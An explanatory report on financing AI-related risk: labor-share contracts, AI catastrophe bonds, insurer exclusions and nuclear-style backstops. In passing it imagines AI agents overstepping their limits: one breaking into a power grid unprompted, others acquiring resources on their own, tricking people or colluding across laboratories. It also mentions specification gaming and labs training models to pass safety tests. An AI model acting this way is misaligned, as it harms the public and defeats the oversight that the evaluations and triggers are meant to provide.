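Shiller proposed livelihood insurance for ordinary people. Knowledge at Wharton explains that it pays when the average income in the holder's occupation falls, regardless of the holder's own income, so a translator can't collect by working less. If translators' average income fell by 30%, someone who had insured $50,000 would receive $15,000 a year, even if they had kept all their clients. During the coronavirus pandemic, the American government sent money to nearly everybody because it could not measure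 how much each person had lost. *Toward Livelihood Insurance* argues that such policies would have directed payments to people in the worst-hit occupations, such as restaurant workers.

Households still can't readily buy this cover. Money and Banking's *Financial Innovation and Risk Management* (2014) describes the ideal insurance pool as a large group of people with unrelated risks. Translators, paralegals and programmers would make a poor pool because AI could hit them all in the same year. Shiller conceded, in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The New Financial Order* (2004), that insurers might be unable to hedge the policies they sold without large markets covering many occupations. Workers also may not want the policies until the danger is obvious and the price has risen. House price futures, the most prominent of Shiller's ideas to reach an American exchange, have been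 listed on CME since 2006, but hardly anybody trades them.

### Payments linked to GDP in Argentina and Greece

A few governments have issued securities whose payments depend on national income, usually when they had little power to refuse. When Argentina restructured its debt in 2005, it gave creditors warrants that paid out in years when the economy was above a set size and had grown by more than about 3%. Investors at first valued the warrants at roughly two cents per dollar of face value, but two years later, after strong growth, they traded above 15 cents. Argentina therefore got little in return for a promise that cost it billions.

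In 2014 Argentina's statisticians adopted a new base year, and their estimate of 2013 growth fell from well above the threshold to slightly below it. The government paid nothing. Investors sued, and in 2023 a London court ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion.

Greece attached similar securities to its restructured bonds in 2012. Greek output never reached the threshold, so the securities never paid out. In 2025 the government moved to buy them all back for about €156 million, a quarter of a cent per euro of face value. Investors put almost no value on an unfamiliar contract that few people trade, and a seller of any contract linked to AI and wages should expect a similarly low price.

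### A contract on workers' share of income

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income from producing the country's output. Suppose a state government buys a ten-year contract on $10 billion that pays 2% of that sum, or $200 million, each year for every percentage point the share is below 50%. The state would receive $80 million a year at 49.6% and $1 billion a year at 45%.

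National income is a similar measure, but it subtracts wear and tear on buildings and machines, and workers' pay is a little over 60% of it. A contract that used the wrong measure might never pay out.

To set a price, the seller has to guess how likely each outcome is in a typical year.

| Workers' share | Payment | Seller's guess at the probability | Payment × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 0 | 60% | 0 |
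| 48% | $400 million | 25% | $100 million |
| 45% | $1 billion | 10% | $100 million |
| 40% | $2 billion | 5% | $100 million |

The average payment is $300 million a year, and a seller who dislikes the risk might charge $400 million. Nobody has a good basis for estimating the last two probabilities, and they account for two thirds of the cost.

### Who would sell it

AI companies look like natural sellers of this protection. If AI disappoints, they collect premiums when they badly need money, and if AI replaces workers, they pay out of high profits, so the trade would make both sides safer. A $1 billion payment to one state would be painful but affordable for a company with OpenAI's revenue of about $50 billion a year.

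AI laboratories are too small to be the only sellers of the contract. A five-point fall in labor's share of national income is worth about $1.6 trillion a year, over thirty times OpenAI's revenue. Most of that money would go to the companies that use AI and to their shareholders, so they are natural sellers too. A bank that replaces half its staff with software, another large employer, or an investment fund that owns the whole stock market could sell the contract and expect to be richer when it had to pay.

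A single AI company is a riskier seller, because workers may lose their jobs to a competitor's product, and the company would then owe money just after losing out to that competitor. Its shareholders may also object to giving up part of the gains they invested for, and its executives may be reluctant to sign a contract that pays out when people lose their income.

### Margin calls and default

The state needs some assurance that the seller will still be solvent in 2036. Oracle illustrates the risk, since market prices imply a 27% chance that it will default within five years. Requiring full collateral, as event-contract exchanges do, would remove this risk. But even if the contract capped payments at $2 billion a year, the seller would have to set aside $20 billion to earn $400 million a year, which few companies would accept.

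The usual compromise is margin, which the seller tops up as the contract becomes more valuable. At an interest rate of 4%, ten yearly payments that average $300 million are worth about $2.4 billion. If an alarming new AI system doubled the expected payments, the seller would have to post another $2.4 billion within days, even though the payment due that year might still be only $80 million. A company whose shares were soaring could raise the money. But the news could also come in a week like the first one of November 2026, and the seller would then have to sell assets while everyone else was selling. The insurer AIG had sold default swaps on mortgage securities, and in 2008 it needed an $85 billion loan from the Federal Reserve because it could not find the cash to meet its counterparties' demands for more collateral.

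The state could face margin calls too if it paid its premium year by year. In an investment bust, profits would shrink and the workers' share might rise to 52%. The contract would lose value, and the state would owe margin just as its tax revenue was falling. It could avoid this by paying the whole premium, about $3.2 billion, at the start.

### Payouts that miss the loss

In a hypothetical state, residents earn $800 billion a year and pay 5% of it, or $40 billion, in state tax. The workers' share starts at 50%.

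| Event | National output | Workers' share | Change in the state's wage tax | Contract pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement in a flat economy | No change | 45% | −$4 billion | $1 billion |
| Displacement during a boom | +20% | 45% | +$3.2 billion | $1 billion |
| Ordinary recession | −10% | 50% | −$4 billion | 0 |
| Displacement mainly in this state | No change | 49% | −$4 billion | $0.2 billion |

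The state can fix the first row by buying four times as much cover. The second row is harder to fix because the state receives $1 billion it doesn't need for its budget. Total pay there has grown by 8%, since 45% of the larger economy is more than 50% of the old one. A contract on the level of pay would avoid this, but it would also pay out in every recession and cost far more. Requiring both the share and the level to fall would keep the price down. Neither contract helps in the last row, where the losses are local. A contract on pay within the state would help, though it would attract fewer traders.

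The workers' share can also change for reasons unrelated to most workers. Official statistics generally count stock that employers give to staff as pay. If Anthropic's staff received stock worth a tenth of the company in one year, about $170 billion, that would add half a point to the national workers' share and cut the state's payment by more than $100 million, reducing the compensation for other workers.

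Revisions matter because the payment depends on a small difference between two large numbers. If statisticians revised profits upward, raising total income by 1%, the share would drop from 49.6% to 49.1%. The payment would more than double, from $80 million to about $180 million, although nobody's pay had changed. Shiller's *Macro Markets* has a chapter on index revisions. The simplest rule is to settle on the figure published on a fixed date and ignore later changes. Both sides then accept some errors, but neither can delay settlement to wait for a better number. The contract should also say what happens if the statisticians change their definitions.

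### Taxes and transfers instead

A government that can tax has less need of the contract, because Chen's plan to tax the winners and pay the losers involves no premium and no seller who might default. But the government would have to raise tax rates. If $1.6 trillion a year moved from pay to company profits, the 21% federal tax on profits would bring in about $340 billion more. If the government had been collecting 25% of that pay in income and payroll taxes, it would lose $400 billion, leaving it about $60 billion short before it compensated anybody. A contract also has the advantage of fixing the payment before anyone knows who will win.

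Congress could write the contract's formula into law, promising each state a payment for every percentage point by which the workers' share falls below 50%. It already does something similar by providing extra weeks of unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. The federal government doesn't post margin, and it can tax gains wherever in the country they appear. But Congress could repeal the law, and the payments would depend on a figure that the government's own statisticians produce.

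A country that imports its AI can use a contract with foreign sellers to obtain money that its own tax system can't collect, without the large initial outlay of buying foreign shares. The sellers would still have to be able to pay, and the country would have to trust foreign courts to enforce the contract.

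## Can catastrophe bonds cover an AI disaster?

Investors in catastrophe bonds hand over the full sum they could lose at the start, so the protection doesn't depend on the seller's finances years later, as it would with a ten-year contract on workers' pay. In late November 2026 Artemis, a publication that tracks the market, counted $67.6 billion of these bonds outstanding. Most of them cover property damage from events such as storms and earthquakes. Two groups of researchers have proposed similar bonds for harm caused by AI.

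### How the money moves

Suppose an insurer, called the sponsor, wants $100 million of cover against hurricanes for three years. It uses a special-purpose company that has no other business or debts, so no other creditor has a claim on the company's money. Investors buy $100 million of bonds from this company. The company invests their cash in very safe assets, usually funds that hold Treasury bills, which serve as the collateral.

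Each year the sponsor pays the company a premium, which traders call the spread, of perhaps 8% of the $100 million cover. The company passes this $8 million on to the investors along with the interest on the collateral. If Treasury bills yield 4%, the investors receive $12 million a year. If no hurricane meets the trigger within three years, the company returns the investors' $100 million, and the sponsor has paid $24 million in premiums. If one does, the company pays the sponsor out of the collateral and the investors get what is left.

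A catastrophe bond can pay out part of its principal, depending on the size of the loss. In late 2025 the London insurer Beazley secured $300 million of cover against cyberattacks, according to Artemis' *Beazley secures the biggest cyber cat bond so far*. The riskiest part, $60 million of "Class C" notes, covers 60% of Beazley's losses between $500 million and $600 million. An attack that cost Beazley $550 million would cost the Class C investors $30 million. Beazley or its other reinsurers would bear the first $500 million, which gives Beazley a reason to choose its customers carefully.

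### Bonds against cyberattacks

Cyber bonds are the closest thing to an AI bond that investors have bought. *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024), a report for the insurer-funded Geneva Association, describes the first deals. Beazley sold $71.5 million of bonds privately between January and September 2023. In November and December of that year, AXIS sold $75 million, Chubb $150 million and Beazley another $140 million under Rule 144A, which lets large institutions trade securities not registered for public sale.

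None of these bonds is reported to have paid out. AXIS's bond matured on 30 January 2026 and the issuer redeemed it, according to the Bermuda Stock Exchange's *Delisting of Long Walk Reinsurance Ltd Series 2024-1* (2026). The market had one serious scare in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars. Most of it fell on businesses that had no insurance for the outage.

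Investors then demanded much less compensation for the risk. The usual measure of this is the *multiple*, which is the spread divided by the expected loss. Expected loss is the share of their money that a risk model predicts investors will lose in an average year. Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded* reports an average multiple of 10.71 on Beazley's three 2024 bonds and 6.84 on the late-2025 bond, a fall of 36%. The multiple fell even though the modelled risk had risen slightly, mainly because more investors wanted the bonds and understood them better.

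Sales then stopped for most of 2026, until Beazley returned on 23 November with a bond it hoped would raise at least $200 million (Evans, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*). In the meantime, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, had unsettled the cyber industry. The investment manager Man Group argued in July that existing bonds could withstand the turbulence (Willard, 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*).

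Cyber catastrophe bonds already cover some AI disasters, though their terms don't refer to AI. Most pay out when the insurer's own cyber losses pass a set level, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the ransomware. But cyber policies commonly exclude war and the failure of public infrastructure such as power lines, so most losses from an AI-run attack on a power grid would not be covered.

### Reti and Weil's proposal

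In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose that the companies developing the most advanced AI sponsor catastrophe bonds. If an AI catastrophe defined in the bond happened, the bond's collateral would pay for the damage. Developers with worse safety practices would pay investors a higher rate.

They guess that five large laboratories might each pay about $10 million a year, or $50 million together. They put the expected loss at 2% a year and add a "risk multiple" of four to six times that figure, which gives a yearly payment of 10% to 14% of the cover. At those rates, $50 million a year buys between $357 million and $500 million of cover, which matches their range of $350–500 million.

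However, their multiple isn't the one the market uses. They calculate the payment as 2% + 4 × 2% = 10%, whereas the market multiple is the whole payment divided by the expected loss, or 10% / 2% = 5. Their range of four to six is therefore five to seven in market terms. They justify it with Artemis's historical multiples of roughly two to five, which already include the expected loss, so they count that loss twice. With a market multiple of four to six, the payment would be 8% to 12% and the cover $417–625 million.

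| Bond | Expected loss a year | Spread | Market multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All catastrophe bonds, late 2025 (average) | – | – | 2.4 |
| Beazley cyber bonds, 2024 (average) | 1.15% | 12.25% | 10.7 |
| Beazley cyber bond, late 2025 (average) | 1.39% | 8.83% | 6.8 |
| Its Class C notes | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |
| Proposed AI bond, cheapest case | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| Proposed AI bond, dearest case | 2% | 14% | 7 |

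The slip happens to bring their price close to that of the Class C notes, which have almost the same expected loss. That price is still probably too low for a first AI bond, because investors had several years to get used to cyber bonds before they accepted 10.5%. At the 2024 multiple, an AI bond would cost 21% a year, and $50 million would buy only $233 million of cover. The 21% may be too high, because multiples tend to be higher on bonds that are less likely to pay out. If investors instead wanted the same 11.1 percentage points above the expected loss as in 2024, the price would be 13.1% and the cover $382 million.

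Even the larger figure, $500 million, is only $100 million for each of the five laboratories if they share it equally. A disaster on the scale of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which Trout says cost about $10 billion, would cause losses twenty times the total coverage. Reti and Weil call their figure a floor and think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years. At their prices, the laboratories would then pay between $300 million and $700 million a year together.

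### A price without a loss history

Insurers and bond investors usually estimate risk from past losses. Hurricane records go back more than a century, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Reti and Weil concede that the true probability of such a catastrophe is highly uncertain.

A few years without a payout would be little evidence of the bond's true expected loss. If the bond pays all or nothing, an expected loss of 2% a year means one payout every fifty years on average, and an 82% chance of no payout in ten years. If the true figure were 6%, that chance would still be 54%. Investors may not need to know which figure is right, since at a spread of 10% they would make money on average in either case. The sponsor has more reason to care, since it would be paying five times the expected loss if the figure is 2% and less than twice if it is 6%.

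One way to improve the estimate is to have professionals cost invented disasters. The US Treasury does this for terrorism, and Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI. Once a year the Treasury sends insurers a detailed scenario, and they must estimate their own losses and the government's share of them. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that hits several data centres in Virginia with a malware attack on a large cloud provider. The exercise costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. An investor could use an AI version to estimate roughly how much of a bond an AI disaster would use up, but not how often to expect one, and the bond's price depends on both.

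Insurers have sometimes guessed frequencies well with little data. Trout describes how nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude, while the latest government report at the time estimated one in 20,000. Trout, who works for a start-up that insures AI, adds that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, which nobody can do with a reactor. He is more worried about how fast the technology changes. The nuclear comparison doesn't help with that, because a reactor built in 1975 was much the same machine in 1985, while a three-year AI bond sold in December 2026 would have to cover whatever its sponsor released in 2029. Other researchers would avoid market pricing and set a fee by surveying experts.

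The price of an AI bond would be a poor measure of how likely investors think a catastrophe is. At a 10% spread, the implied expected loss would be 4.1% a year if investors priced the bond like an average catastrophe bond, but 0.9% if they priced it like Beazley's 2024 cyber bonds. Reti and Weil argue that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the risk might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But it could also mean that investors didn't understand the trigger or didn't want to read a long document about it. The price also wouldn't reflect fear of extinction, because an investor who expects extinction loses nothing extra by holding the bond.

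### Paying developers to be careful

Insurance reduces the incentive to avoid the loss it covers, but Reti and Weil want the bonds to increase it. An independent body would score each developer's safety practices on a Catastrophic Risk Index, and the developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on its score. Reti and Weil think METR, the UK's AI safety institute and similar organisations could supply much of what the index needs.

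The surcharge would be too small to change much, and no executive would delay a model to avoid it. If the best-scoring laboratory pays 10% and the worst 14%, each on $100 million of cover, the difference is $4 million a year. OpenAI takes that in about forty minutes at its current revenue of roughly $50 billion. With $1 billion of cover each, the difference would be $40 million, or seven hours of revenue.

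A legal requirement could have a much stronger effect. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators might make bond cover a condition of a licence, as they require liability cover for nuclear plants. A developer that scored so badly that nobody would buy its bonds would then have to stop. Developers would also have to let outside auditors examine them, which may be more useful than the surcharge.

The more an index matters, the more the companies it rates will try to raise their scores. A laboratory that knows which tests count can train its models to pass them, or hire staff to produce paperwork for auditors. *A Banner Year for Catastrophe Bonds* (Hintze, 2025) reports that North Carolina's property insurers sold a $600 million bond in February 2025 that was the first to encourage risk reduction before a disaster, after several earlier attempts by others had failed. It is much harder to inspect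 an AI company's willingness to cancel a profitable release than to check whether a house has been strengthened.

Trout argues that insurance might still make AI companies more careful. They have too little reason to be careful now, because they are racing each other and a large enough disaster would bankrupt them before they paid for most of the damage. An insurer with its own money at risk would demand safety standards, audit the company and refuse claims after reckless behaviour. The argument is weaker for bonds. Bondholders are scattered and can't inspect the company or cancel the policy once they have bought a three-year bond, so the proposal relies on the index alone to make companies more careful.

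Catastrophe bonds do help with the bankruptcy problem. The money is already in the special-purpose company, so it would still be available if the developer went bankrupt. The contract should require that it be paid directly to the victims, though, because if it went to the developer first, the developer's other creditors might claim it too.

### Losses that arrive with a market crash

Pension funds like catastrophe bonds partly because a hurricane in Florida has little effect on the stock market. But an AI disaster serious enough to trigger a bond would probably also cut the price of AI shares, which many of the same investors own. They would lose money on the bond when they needed it most, so they would demand a higher return.

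Reti and Weil accept the point but see an opportunity, because an investor could collect the interest on AI bonds while betting against technology shares. This protection is expensive. An investor with $10 million in AI bonds who expects AI shares to fall 30% in a disaster would have to sell short $33 million of them to cover the loss. If the shares rose by 10% in a year without a disaster, the short position would lose $3.3 million, while the bonds earned a spread of $1 million to $1.4 million. The trade makes sense for a hedge fund that already wants to bet against AI shares and would like some income while it waits, but there are fewer such funds than pension funds.

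### An attack on a power grid

Suppose an AI agent running on a developer's model breaks into the control systems of a regional power grid without being told to. Five million people lose power for four days, causing $6 billion in losses. The developer has a $100 million catastrophe bond with one year left. Whether the bond pays, and when, depends on its trigger. Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger and a combination. The times in the table are rough guesses for this case.

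| Trigger | Time until victims are paid | How it could miss | What the parties would argue about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court award against the developer | Five years or more | Pays nothing if the developer broke no law | Negligence, causation, the size of a settlement |
| Measured event, such as electricity not delivered | Weeks | Also pays after a storm, unless the terms require proof that AI was involved | Whether an AI did it |
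| AI losses across the whole industry | A year or more | Pays nothing if the total is just under the threshold | Which losses count as AI losses |
| Measured event locks the money, court releases it | Five years or more | As for a court award | Both of the first two |

A payout triggered by a court award would match the developer's loss most closely, but the bond would have expired long before the verdict. Its terms would have to keep the collateral locked up until then, and investors would want interest for that. The developer would also have little reason to fight a claim that its investors would pay, so it might settle generously. Insurers prevent this by controlling the legal defence, which bondholders can't do.

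The grid operator would know within days how many megawatt-hours it had failed to deliver. Reinsurance News reports that Hannover Re sold a similar bond early in 2026, a $35 million deal covering cloud outages. But no meter records whether an AI caused a blackout. Reti and Weil give the example of a trigger that pays out if an AI gains access on its own to resources above some threshold. An AI could do that without hurting anybody, and it could black out a city with very few resources.

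The World Bank's pandemic bonds had measured triggers, and the results were poor. The Bank sold $320 million of them in July 2017 and arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps. The money would go to the poorest countries after an outbreak that was at least twelve weeks old, had killed enough people in more than one country and was still growing. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed about 2,300 people, but almost all of them were in that country, so the bonds paid nothing. Covid-19 met the conditions, but the calculation agent, AIR Worldwide, didn't confirm this until mid-April 2020, eleven weeks after the World Health Organization declared an emergency. By then about 150,000 people had died. The scheme paid about $196 million to 64 countries, and the World Bank didn't renew it.

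The payout conditions on the World Bank's pandemic bonds were strict because that made the bonds cheaper to issue. Investors would have charged more for a bond that paid out in the first month of every outbreak. Strict conditions would also make an AI bond cheaper, and a developer paying the premium itself would have less reason to resist them than the World Bank had.

There is also a precedent for a trigger based on industry-wide losses, which Swiss Re's cyber bond of December 2023 used. Such a trigger avoids the question of whose model attacked the grid, but a careful developer's bond would then pay out for a careless competitor's mistake, which weakens the incentive to be careful. Somebody must still decide which losses AI caused. One reader of the proposal in the AI Frontiers newsletter asked what would happen if an AI tricked a person into helping it, if the person helped willingly,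 or if AIs from several laboratories worked together. In the grid example, the agent might have bought a stolen password from a criminal. The investors stand to lose $100 million, so their lawyers would argue that this was an ordinary crime.

Reti and Weil think the most practical early design may be a combination in which a measured event moves the collateral into escrow and a court later confirms that the developer is liable. Victims would wait as long as with a court award alone, but investors couldn't take their money back when the bond expired the following year.

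An attacker could not profit from a disaster by buying catastrophe bonds, as they might by buying event contracts. If a disaster triggers the bond, it pays its sponsor or the victims, and its buyers lose money.

### Bonds for the systems already in use

Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini propose AI Risk Bonds. They focus on the misbehaviour of present-day systems and deliberately leave aside extinction and other extreme scenarios. Their examples are "specification gaming", where a system follows its instructions literally but in a way nobody wanted, and confident false statements where accuracy matters. They mention a Brazilian court that ordered Google to pay R$20,000 (about $4,000) after its Gemini model wrongly named a man as the owner of a betting site.

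Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini would have each developer write its own trigger, because they think no regulator could list in advance all the ways an AI system might go wrong. Accredited auditors would rate the trigger and the developer's risk management, and investors would demand more interest from badly rated developers. A neutral party would assign the auditors in rotation, and they could not sell consulting to the companies they audit. Both rules are meant to reduce auditors' temptation to please the companies that pay them.

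They support the idea with a small model. An investor has one unit of money and chooses between a safe asset, which returns *r*, and the bond. The bond returns *R* unless the system does enough harm to set off the trigger, which happens with probability *F*. In that case the investor loses everything. The investor values wealth *w* at 1 − e^(−*aw*), where *a* measures how much they dislike risk. In a competitive market the two choices must be equally attractive:

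(1 − *F*) × (1 − e^(−*aR*)) = 1 − e^(−*ar*)

Solving for the bond's return gives

*R* = −(1/*a*) × ln[(e^(−*ar*) − *F*) ÷ (1 − *F*)]

If the chance of a payout, *F*, is at least e^(−*ar*), no interest rate would persuade the investor to buy the bond. With a safe return of 4% (*r* = 1.04) and *a* = 2, that threshold is about 12.5%.

In the model, the harm a system might do follows a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve. The chance of a payout depends on how far the trigger lies below the average outcome and on investors' uncertainty, *s*.

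| Distance from average outcome to trigger | Investors' uncertainty, *s* | Chance of a payout | Return above the safe asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 3.9% | 16.8 points |
| 4 | 1 | 1.8% | 6.9 points |
| 6 | 1 | 0.25% | 0.9 points |

The first two rows illustrate the result that Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini find most interesting. A developer that explains its system better reduces *s* and pays less interest, even if the system itself hasn't changed. The model exaggerates the saving because its investor puts everything into one bond, while a real fund would put in perhaps 1%. The result also assumes that disclosure only makes investors more certain. An audit that uncovered a serious fault would also lower the average outcome they expect, and a developer that suspects such a fault has good reason to disclose little.

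The last row is a bigger problem for the proposal. Making the trigger harder to meet cuts the interest from 6.9 points to 0.9. Investors lose money only when the trigger is met, so a trigger that is almost never met pays the least interest in Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini's own model, although they expect investors to demand higher yields when triggers are too narrow. Investors would demand higher yields for vague triggers, because they can't price them. The people a system might harm need a broad trigger, but they aren't party to the deal. Somebody would have to set a minimum breadth on their behalf, probably the kind of regulator that the proposal is meant to make unnecessary.

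Catastrophe bonds also suit these harms badly. A $4,000 award is better covered by ordinary liability insurance, since setting up a special-purpose company for it would cost far too much. A bond that paid out based on a whole year's total claims might work better. Chubb secured the first cyber bond of that type in late 2025, for $150 million.

### Insurers' withdrawal from AI risk

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI, and people in the industry generally agree that they cover it by default. Insurers are preparing to exclude it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Insurers don't have to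 use the exclusions once they are approved, so the effect will depend on how many add them when policies come up for renewal.

A few specialist insurers do offer AI cover. CFC added it explicitly to seven products in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Their limits are about $25–50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of about $300 million, and Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. Reti and Weil's bonds would provide $350–500 million for five laboratories, only somewhat more than OpenAI's cover alone.

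CSIS applies a standard checklist of nine conditions for an insurable risk and finds that generative AI fails three. The largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will occur, and insurers cannot see how their customers use AI. A catastrophe bond helps with the first problem because it brings in money from outside the insurance industry. But bond investors know no more than insurers about how often losses will occur, and much less about the customers and how they use AI.

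The exclusions could make AI bonds both more attractive and harder to sell. Companies that can't buy ordinary cover will look for alternatives. But in the cyber market, the insurer Beazley picks its customers, asks about their security, pays the everyday claims and passes only the largest losses to investors. If few insurers write AI cover, nobody will do that work for AI, and developers will have to sponsor bonds themselves. New York's public transport authority sponsored a $200 million bond in 2013, after Hurricane Sandy had flooded its subway, but its investors only had to study the height of storm surges.

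### What investors have bought so far

Nobody appears to have issued a bond on AI liability. Artemis' newest listings in late November 2026 include a cyber bond but none on AI. In September, an executive at CyberCube, which models cyber risk, called AI risk a future factor for investors in insurance-linked securities (Evans, 2026, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*). A lack of money isn't the obstacle, since sponsors issued a record $11.3 billion of catastrophe bonds in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 catastrophe bond and related insurance-linked securities (ILS) market report* (2026). Investors will also take on risks with a thin loss history, such as the terrorism risk covered by a deal in Artemis' *Q1 2026 catastrophe bond and related insurance-linked securities (ILS) market report*.

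The AI deals that brokers spent 2026 trying to arrange would insure data-centre buildings. *Capital markets, ILS well-structured to absorb data centre nat cat risks* (Willard, 2026) reports that developers are putting many expensive data centres in places prone to natural disasters, and that ordinary insurers are running short of capacity to cover them. A data-centre catastrophe bond was still elusive in June, according to *Data centre catastrophe bonds may not be the El Dorado* (Adler, 2026). In August the broker Marsh (2026) launched Stratus, an exchange on which 30 providers, some from outside traditional insurance, offer up to $10 billion of property cover for a single placement.

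Such a bond would pay a data centre's owner after a tornado, but not the people who lost power in the grid example, even if the agent had been running in that building. It is easier to sell because investors already have models of tornadoes, and because tornadoes barely affect the stock market. Size is the difficulty, since a single $10 billion campus is worth about 15% of all the catastrophe bonds in existence, and on 1 December a panel of investors and other specialists still named pricing and concentration as the main problems (Willard, 2026, *ILS capital can absorb data centre exposures*).

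## At what size of loss do these contracts stop working?

A single $10 billion data-centre campus is already too large for the catastrophe-bond market to cover easily, and an AI disaster could cost far more. A contract protects its buyer only if the promised money exists, the counterparty survives, a court can enforce payment, and the claimant is alive to receive it.

| Loss | Does the money exist? | Does the counterparty survive? | Can a court enforce the contract? | Is the claimant alive? |
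|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $50 billion | Only if insurers, AI firms and governments pool it | Probably, but it may stop selling cover | Yes, after years | Yes |
| $5 trillion | Only through a very large government | Few private ones | Probably | Usually |
| Collapse of states | No | No | No | Perhaps |
| Extinction | No | No | No | No |

### $500 million

Investors could easily supply $500 million through a catastrophe bond. Sponsors had issued more than $20 billion of these bonds in 2026 by mid-November (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026*). The newest deals on Artemis' list range from $100 million to $475 million, so a $500 million bond would be slightly larger than any of these and would add less than 1% to the market.

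Ordinary insurers could also absorb a hit of $400 million or $500 million from one company, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. He worries more about a fault in a widely used model causing thousands of claims at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). If one faulty model led 1,000 businesses to claim $50 million each on their AI cover, insurers would owe $50 billion.

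### $50 billion

A loss of $50 billion equals about three quarters of all outstanding catastrophe bonds. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, have much more money. The broker Aon put their capital at a record $800 billion in mid-2026, including $144.5 billion from catastrophe bonds and other outside investment (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026, *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*). Another broker, Gallagher Re, counted $648 billion at the end of 2025 (ProgramBusiness, 2026, *Reinsurance Capital Hits Record $648 Billion in 2025, Gallagher Re Reports*).

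On either count, the loss would use up less than 8% of reinsurers' capital. But that capital also has to cover losses from hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else they insure, so they would risk only a small part of it on AI.

Insurers can survive a loss of this size and still stop selling cover. Trout recounts that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, after which they limited terrorism cover or left the market. Large building projects then stalled because banks often lend only to insured borrowers. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with only $100 billion of direct damage could reduce GDP by several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers withdrew in the same way.

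Courts would still work, but slowly. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya attack, because the insurers argued that the attack was an act of war. They settled in January 2024, according to CSIS.

### A backstop modelled on nuclear power

The US government dealt with a similar gap in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover nuclear plants at a price the operators could pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, these contributions could reach $15 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). A 5% surcharge and the private insurance can bring the total to about $16.3 billion.

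Owners pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full contributions would take more than six years. Above the limit, owners owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether to compensate victims. The act does not specify where that money would come from.

The first layer has worked. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The NRC, which regulates American reactors, puts the total paid in claims and legal costs at about $71 million. No American accident has reached the second layer. The Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, whereas the Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion.

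CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar scheme for AI in stages. It cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues with about $500 million of private insurance, an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, and federal backing for both. If five developers shared a $15 billion pool equally, each would owe up to $3 billion, about nineteen times what a reactor owner owes per reactor.

Private cover for AI would also cost much more than private cover for nuclear power. A site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for its $500 million of insurance. At the lowest price Reti and Weil suggest for an AI catastrophe bond, the same cover would cost $50 million a year. Nuclear insurers know where every reactor is, and a single agency licenses every one, but anyone can download an open-weight AI model and run it without joining an insurance pool.

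### Harm greater than a firm's assets

The Trump administration wants to rely on legal liability to keep AI safe. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would be more effective than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents address whether the developer or the user must pay when an AI agent causes harm.

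Even clear liability rules would lose their force once the harm exceeded what the firm owned. As *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) explains, the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that people disregard liability beyond their assets. Suppose a precaution would lower the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The table shows how much two firms would spend on it because of liability.

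| Harm from the disaster | Value of the precaution to victims | Most that a firm worth $1.7 trillion would spend | Most that a start-up worth $2 billion would spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| $50 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $2 million |
| $5 trillion | $5 billion | $1.7 billion | $2 million |

The larger firm is about the size of Anthropic after its first day of trading. Liability can still make a firm that large take full account of a $50 billion disaster, which was true of almost no independent AI laboratory a few years ago. For the start-up, losses above $2 billion add nothing to the effect of liability.

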